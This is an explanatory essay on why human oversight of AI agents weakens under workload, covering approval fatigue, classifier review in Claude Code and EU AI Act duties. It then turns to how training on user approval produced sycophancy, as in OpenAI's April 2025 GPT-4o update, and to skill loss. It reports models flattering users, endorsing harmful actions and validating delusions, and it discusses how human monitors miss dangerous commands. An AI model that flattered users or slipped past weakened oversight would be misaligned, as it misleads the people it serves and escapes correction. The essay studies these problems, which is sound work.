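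Bainbridge also saw a problem with having a person check a computer that decides faster than people can and takes more into account. The overseer cannot follow each decision, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor test of its results. She suggested making the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient.

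Taking over from an automated system is harder than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong and a person who mostly monitors gets little practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. A plant operator watches dials that hardly move, while an agent's user may face a stream of requests for approval. Harmful requests are still rare, though, so the user is also looking for something she almost never sees. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises this research tradition, arguing that human-factors specialists treat variation in how people perform as a liability to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. An overseer who departs from the procedure may prevent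 an accident that nobody planned for, and a test that counts the known errors she catches would not measure this.

### How workload changes what gets through

A simple formula shows why an arrangement that works for a few actions can fail for many. Let *N* be the number of actions an agent takes, *b* the share that are harmful, and *d* the share of harmful actions that the overseer catches and corrects. The number of harmful actions that pass review is

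N·b·(1 − d)

If the overseer has a fixed amount of time, *d* will probably fall as *N* grows. With 100 minutes, for example, she can spend a minute on each of 100 actions but only six seconds on each of 1,000. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | N | b | d | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 100 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Heavy workload | 1,000 | 1% | 0.50 | 5 |
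| Heavy workload, safer agent | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Heavy workload, safer agent, overseer who has almost stopped looking | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

From the first row to the second, the agent does ten times as much and the overseer is five times as likely to miss each harmful action, so 50 times as many harmful actions get through.

The last row complicates Bainbridge's irony. A more reliable agent may make its overseer complacent, but here the two together still let through less harm than a less reliable agent with a more attentive overseer. Better automation can reduce total harm even while making human review almost useless. That benefit could disappear if the few remaining failures are much more serious.

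Having the doctor review only the actions that software flags, as with doubtful advice, would also give her more time for each one. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 actions in the heavy-workload case and she reviews them at *d* = 0.9. On average, she would then catch more harmful actions than if she reviewed all 1,000, as long as the software flags more than about 56% of the harmful ones (0.5 ÷ 0.9). If it flagged 8 of the 10, an average of 2.8 would get through instead of 5. About one in 12 of the actions she reviewed would be harmful, rather than one in 100, which should make it easier for her to stay alert.

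### How developers supervise their agents

Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software development, where agents write and run code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it, and broke large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because an agent finishes each small piece quickly and the developer can check the result. When developers did look, they often relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Redirecting an agent partway through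 was unreliable, and one developer usually stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

The developers discussed checking the finished code more than any other kind of oversight. One said of serious projects, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." But they found it hard to review code they had not written. One who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, spent quite a while working out how the agent's code worked. Asking the agent for a fix meant reviewing all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

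Some therefore took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests only cover what someone thought to test. Interviews can't show how often errors got through as a result.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Learn Anthropic's summary of a February 2026 study by Anthropic, describes how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

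Experienced users may be supervising differently rather than less. According to the findings reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, they stop reviewing each action and intervene when needed. This is plausible and would be a sensible use of limited attention. It also resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that people can judge a fast computer only at a higher level.

The figures are weaker evidence for this reading than they first appear. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while one who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt it, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If a turn grew from 10 actions to 20, interruptions per 100 actions would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.45. Part of the change may also reflect users' preferences. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy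 in practice* (2026), another repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that the default settings required approval for every action, so users may have been adjusting the product to suit them as they got to know it.

To find out whether supervision works, researchers have to know which actions were dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

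Anthropic also tested "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

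Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that *d* falls as *N* grows. More breaks might restore some attention, but in this experiment testers let most of the dangerous commands through even when they had seen few requests.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on her own project, which probably made them less careful. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, which gave it a reason to prefer this conclusion. An independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code.

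The company's data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which does not necessarily mean they were careless. If only 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

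By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

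Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Still, the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

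For routine commands, then, the classifier looks like a better reviewer than a typical user, though someone still has to notice when it fails, as with Bainbridge's alarms. The experiment also did not test how much harm experienced users catch when they supervise as they seem to prefer, by letting the agent run and interrupting it. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. This is reasonable if it leaves people with a few important decisions, but an "approve" button alone will not give them enough support.

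### Designing for the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make good oversight harder. A user must act as the agent's safety reviewer while doing her own work. The information she needs is spread across plans, tool choices and long reasoning records, which appear faster than she can read them and may change or disappear. Rules for human oversight list what she must be able to do, but seldom address whether she realistically can.

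People supervising an AI system naturally fall back on quick judgements when most requests are routine, and they do not easily switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The phrase covers two processes that need different remedies. Attention may fade within a session, as Anthropic's experiment suggests, and a break may restore it. Over months, people may also lose the skill they need to judge the work, and a break would not restore that.

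The paper proposes six groups of supports. Developers would build some into the agent, and the organisations that use it would have to provide the others.

| Support | Examples | What it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records her own decision before seeing the agent's, or says what evidence would change her mind | Careful thought about important actions |
| Decision design | The organisation decides which actions need approval, groups related ones for review, and checks simple properties automatically | The number of decisions she faces |
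| Behavioral monitoring | Managers track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or plant known errors | Knowledge of how well review is working |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI and practise spotting likely errors | Her ability to understand and correct a problem |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts | Attention over time |
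| Role design | Overseers have relevant expertise, do not benefit from approving, and face no output targets that discourage scrutiny | Her willingness and ability to intervene |

The evidence on workload most directly supports decision design, because it reduces the number of actions a person must judge. Friction has to be rare to work. If the hospital's software asked a doctor to justify every renewal, she would probably learn to type something without thinking, much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

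A hospital could estimate *d* by planting errors, but not from approval rates. If it planted 20 wrong renewals and doctors caught 12, its estimate would be 0.6, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A hospital could reduce this problem by telling staff that it runs such tests and revealing each one straight afterwards. It would also have to make sure that no planted renewal reached a patient.

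Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Staff who know managers track review time may simply leave the page open longer. Users may also dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Much of the inventory comes from research on other kinds of automation, though a few proposals are new. The paper does not test the supports on people overseeing agents.

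One objection the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow over many steps. Anthropic's February figures suggest that people adapt how they supervise agents, but not that they get better at catching harm.

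Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that people rarely read explanations closely and that no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule or an overseer who doesn't understand the task. A third objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail anyway.

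Better alignment lowers *b* in the formula, and a low enough *b* could compensate for a weak overseer. But the organisation would need to know that *b* was low, and it could not learn this from approvals by people who miss most harmful actions. It would need an independent check, such as a detailed audit of a random sample of actions.

### Who is responsible when oversight fails

If a doctor approves 1,000 prescription renewals in a night and one of them kills a patient, the hospital's records will show that she approved it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

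Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. Later accounts gave more weight to the control room's design and to managers who had cut corners on maintenance. But even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation from the decisions by designers, managers and regulators that shaped the operators' choices.

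Elish sees the same risk with self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. The driver's job was the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had said people could not sustain for long.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

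Weak oversight stops some harmful actions, but an organisation can easily cancel that benefit by trusting the reviewer and giving the agent more work. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If a reviewer with that catch rate makes an organisation confident enough to allow 16% more actions of the same kind, about as many harmful ones get through as with no reviewer (1.16 × 0.864 ≈ 1).

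Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case through a democratic process. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who have much more control over it than the workers who oversee it. But it would be expensive, and a small agency might struggle to run a convincing trial.

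The European Union's AI Act still relies heavily on human oversight, but it says more than many policies about what this involves. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for problems;
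- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together catch three quarters if their mistakes were independent. They would catch fewer if they tended to make the same mistakes, for example because a photograph was blurred.

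Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of the steps an overseer must take, but it does not limit how many decisions she reviews or how quickly. Article 26(2) fills some of this gap. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, it makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for the overseer's competence, training, authority and support. Adequate support could reasonably include enough time to review each decision. Awareness of automation bias protects less than such support, since people may trust a machine even after a warning.

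These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, that law took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent does not count as high-risk merely because it acts, so Article 14 may never apply to many coding and office agents.

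Regulators must also decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the hospital's software has a stop button and that the doctor has completed her training. The inspector would have to test her at four in the morning, with 200 other renewals waiting, to learn whether she would stop a dangerous one.

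## How users' approval changes models and models change users

When a doctor gives an AI assistant's answer a thumbs-up, she may be helping to train the assistant's next version. Developers such as OpenAI use ratings like hers, among other signals, to shape a model's behaviour. That behaviour then affects what users believe and what they expect to hear next time. These changes build up over many conversations and several versions of the model, so someone who checks one answer at a time can't see them.

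### How the loop works

The loop starts when users rate an answer highly or come back for similar ones. Developers turn these reactions into a reward, often with a *preference model*, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. If people like hearing that they are right, the assistant learns to tell them so. Its users may then become more confident and more used to agreement, and give lower ratings to answers that challenge them.

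Sycophancy is the tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy or good advice. It can arise even when users value accuracy more than agreement, because they can easily tell whether an answer agrees with them but often can't tell whether it is accurate.

Suppose doctors ask the hospital's assistant whether a patient's record supports the diagnosis they suspect. Any answer has a 40% chance of a thumbs-up. Agreement adds 20 percentage points. Accuracy adds 30, but only if the doctor recognises it, which she does for a share *q* of accurate answers. When her suspicion is right, the accurate answer also agrees with her. When it is wrong, the two possible answers earn different approval:

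- The accurate answer gets a thumbs-up 40 + 30*q* percent of the time.
- The agreeing answer gets one 60 percent of the time.

Training on approval therefore favours the agreeing answer whenever doctors recognise fewer than two-thirds of accurate answers. If they recognise only a third, for example, the accurate answer gets 50% approval and the agreeing one gets 60%.

If the doctors' suspicions are right 80% of the time, an assistant that is always accurate gets a thumbs-up in 66% of cases (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50), and one that always agrees gets 68% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60). A company that compared them by approval would choose the one that always agrees, even though it is wrong in 20% of cases.

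The preference for agreement could then grow. If doctors got so used to agreement that it added 25 points instead of 20, they would have to recognise five-sixths of accurate answers before training favoured accuracy. Doctors who dislike flattery might also stop using the assistant, leaving the ratings to those who enjoy it.

Developers usually combine users' approval with other signals, such as correctness. Suppose the accurate answer scores 5 points higher than the agreeing one on another signal, but 10 points lower on users' approval. The table shows what happens when the developer gives users' approval more weight, when the other signal becomes weaker, and when both happen.

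| Weight on users' approval | Other signal's preference for the accurate answer | Combined preference for the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | +2.0 |
| 30% | 5 points | +0.5 |
| 20% | 3 points | +0.4 |
| 30% | 3 points | −0.9 |

The answer that agrees with the user beats the accurate one only when the two changes are combined, so a developer who tested each change separately could miss the problem.

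### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. For such updates, staff often test many small changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate it before launch.

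The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

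Before launch, OpenAI ran standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide. None of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance.

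Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing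 instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users' feedback thus contributed to the fault and helped expose it. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked the answer, but users can explain in a complaint that the assistant praised a terrible idea.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and let people choose among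 several default personalities.

The commitment to act on testers' doubts addresses the mistake most directly. The promise about long-term satisfaction is weaker, because people can stay satisfied with an assistant that misleads them. Letting users choose a personality could bring the problem back, since many might choose one that flatters them.

OpenAI wrote its fuller account only four days after starting the rollback and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not say how much weight each reward signal had, or what happened when it removed one change and kept the rest. The account gives good reason to think user ratings contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

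### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They looked for *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can flatter users even while contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

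Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, chosen because members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The human rate was 0% only because of how the posts were chosen, and an individual reader would presumably have sided with some of the writers.

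They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected it. There was a median of 1,432 such replies per model, so if each model answered every statement, a typical one explicitly endorsed only about one in ten, which is still alarming for actions like forgery. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, so the rates may not hold for newer assistants.

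Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma described on Reddit, where users had blamed the writer, and read one AI reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower the affirmed group scored on a scale from 1 to 7.

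| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the real conflicts, participants who received affirming replies believed 25% more strongly that they were right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who received disapproving ones. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

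People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were 13% more willing to return to it in the experiments on tone and real conflicts. This preference could lead a developer to reward sycophancy by accident.

Some obvious defences against sycophancy did not work. A colder tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Many participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", and the effect on judgement was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective.

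Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, they can attribute the differences to what the AI said. But no group received a neutral reply, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from flattery raising people's certainty and how much from criticism lowering it. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. If an ordinary friend would have said something in between, both versions may have moved people away from what they would otherwise have thought.

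The live chat also had no independent verdict on who was right, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they sought ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly so that opinions could shift and partly to avoid distressing people. The experiments measured intentions just after a single exchange, so they cannot show whether anyone's marriage or friendship suffered, or the effects of a year of such advice.

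### A month of use, and a week of real conversations

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. None of these conditions made the model more or less sycophantic.

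People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. The link was clearest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, with a range of 1 to nearly 28.

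Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't establish that longer use caused these outcomes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier scores, but a bad month might have made someone both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The adjustment was also incomplete for dependence and compulsive use, which the researchers first measured at the end of week one, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Any change during that week therefore became part of the starting score. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the drop could reflect the time of year.

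The comparisons between voice and text are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because they adjust for daily time, which the voice itself changed. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text. Someone who talks for five minutes a day is therefore a heavier user than average in the text group but a lighter one in the expressive-voice group, so comparing people with the same daily time means comparing different kinds of people.

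The expressive voice was, however, associated with 42% more daily use time than text, though part of the difference may be that speaking takes longer than reading. A company that rewarded time spent would favour the expressive voice without learning whether it was good for users.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million everyday conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. Claude models classified and summarised the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private messages. The study looked for signs that a conversation could *disempower* the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values.

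A conversation in which this might happen has disempowerment *potential*. Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

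The most common way this happened was sycophantic validation, while outright fabrication was rare. A user might suggest that colleagues were spying on them, the model would confirm it, and the user would return with claims of a larger plot. In other conversations, the model called the user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), a user adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users still held it. In 0.018% (about 270), a user took an action they seemed to regret. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

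The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held across subjects. Conversations in which the user had actually adopted a distorted belief also got an above-average share. Approval was well below average only for conversations with distorted actions or value judgements, which often came with signs of regret. Approval ratings can therefore penalise mistakes that users notice but reward ones they miss, so a promise to maximise long-term satisfaction may not be enough.

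In the same data, disempowerment potential rises over the year, especially from about June 2025. A feedback loop might produce this rise, but there are other explanations. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. As models improved, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about basic errors, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause.

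They also tested whether training would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into it, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common as it chose from more candidates. Their share hardly changed. The preference model did not reproduce the full bias in users' ratings, but it did not discourage disempowering answers either. In terms of the hospital example, its combined preference was close to zero, so a small change in the reward could make it favour or discourage them.

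The study looked at one conversation at a time and could not compare a person's beliefs before and after months of use, which limits what it can show about cause. Someone convinced of a plot may seek out a chatbot that agrees, and the transcript would look much the same if the chatbot had persuaded them. The classifier's main accuracy figure also uses a lenient standard. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so a rating of "moderate" counted as close enough to "severe". Claude's users may also differ from those of other assistants.

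These studies support separate parts of the loop. People prefer sycophantic advice, and one conversation can change their judgement. OpenAI's account suggests that training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic. There is least evidence that the changes in users affect how they later rate models, because none of these studies followed the same people through successive versions of a model.

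### Judging whole interactions

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research should account for this mutual change. The paper, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Irvine, draws on a September 2025 workshop with 70 participants, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. It is theoretical and reports no new experiment.

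In the usual approach, a developer trains a model to maximise

E[r(x, y)]

where x is the user's prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is a learned estimate of how much people will like that answer. Chen and colleagues point out that this treats preferences as fixed and scores each answer separately. They would instead maximise the expected total over a whole interaction,

E[Σ r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; history)]

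where xₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ is what the person does, aₜ is what the AI does, and the history includes everything before that step. The reward now depends on what the person and the AI achieve together, and on how earlier answers have changed the person.

Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.1 more approval than a frank one but makes the user overconfident, which lowers the value of each of their next nine decisions by 0.02. The flattering answer scores 0.1 higher when rated alone but 0.08 lower over the whole interaction, because the later decisions are worth 0.18 less in total.

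Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who at first accepts an assistant's code, checks everything for a while after finding errors, and then relaxes as the assistant proves reliable. Research on human teams suggests that people keep relying on a capable partner who makes occasional mistakes, but withdraw quickly if they suspect deception. Users may not adjust their reliance in these ways when an AI is sycophantic. Cheng's participants saw neither a mistake nor a deception, and many thought the AI was being honest.

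The new formula does not specify what r should reward. Adding up users' approval over a year would not fix the problem, since people whose delusions an AI has endorsed may stay pleased. For programming, Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding correct, maintainable code and proper human oversight, which someone can check independently, but no comparable check exists for most quarrels between friends. Training would also need long records of how people respond to AI, which are expensive to collect and often belong to private companies.

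Chen and colleagues consider three objections. Some researchers would give priority to AI systems that act alone, and others defend tests of single answers because they are cheap and repeatable. The paper's reply to both is that it aims to add to this work, not replace it. A third group considers good collaboration a matter of workplace design. Chen and colleagues answer that a model's behaviour changes what people notice, check and delegate, so the workplace and the model cannot be designed separately.

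The most serious objection is that rewarding a model for how users turn out gives it an incentive to manipulate them. It might withhold information or make a user doubt their own judgement to get better results later. Chen and colleagues answer that such risks strengthen the case for studying the problem. The risks justify research, but not training a widely used assistant this way before anyone knows how to prevent manipulation. It would be safer to use the idea first in evaluation, where developers could measure how people change over many conversations without rewarding the model for changing them.

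### Sycophancy as an alignment failure

An alignment researcher might object that none of this needs a separate field, because people who study deployment have found a bug in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to be sycophantic. The fault came at least partly from the reward signals, and developers can fix it by changing them.

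This account of the cause is largely right. Researchers can also test for sycophancy without any users once they know what to look for. Cheng's endorsement rates come from a static benchmark, and a developer could run something similar before every launch.

But the size of the problem and its effects depend on people. Researchers could use a benchmark to count how often a model takes the user's side, but they needed participants to show that labelling the reply as AI would not protect people, or that people would prefer the AI that made them less willing to apologise. OpenAI also tested its model with users before launch but misread the results, because the test measured whether people liked the model, not how it affected them.

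Describing sycophancy as misalignment also leaves open whose intentions count. Someone who asks "Am I right?" may want to hear yes, and an assistant that says so is, in one sense, trying to do what its user wants. The user might want something different later, and the developer may want something else. Sharma and colleagues allow that their results could partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer. If so, measuring preferences better would not eliminate the behaviour.

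Training also can't give a model the other side of a quarrel, so a model with only one partner's account can't determine who was at fault. If developers just trained it to disagree more, it would wrongly criticise users who had behaved well. The sycophantic replies in Cheng's experiments were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, so a better reply could include a question about how that person would describe what happened. The developer would then have to find out whether users answered the question or went to another assistant that took their side.

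## Whether AI assistance weakens human skill

AI assistants can change their users' skills as well as their beliefs. After a year of letting an assistant write her discharge letters, a doctor may struggle to write one herself when the servers fail. She may also miss mistakes in the assistant's letters, because checking a letter takes much the same knowledge as writing one. Organisations that put a person in charge of an AI system expect that person to catch its errors and take over when it fails, so skill loss weakens a safeguard they rely on. In the oversight formula, skill loss lowers *d*, the share of harmful actions the person catches.

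AI assistance can affect people's use of a skill in three ways that are easy to confuse. An experienced doctor may lose the skill, a trainee who has always had AI may never acquire it, and someone who has it may leave it unused while an AI is there to answer. Practice may restore a lost skill, but a trainee needs teaching, and a person who isn't using her skill needs time and a reason to use it. Researchers can tell a lost skill from an unused one only by testing people without the AI.

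### Losing a skill once held

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. It compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

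*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) before they began using AI and 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

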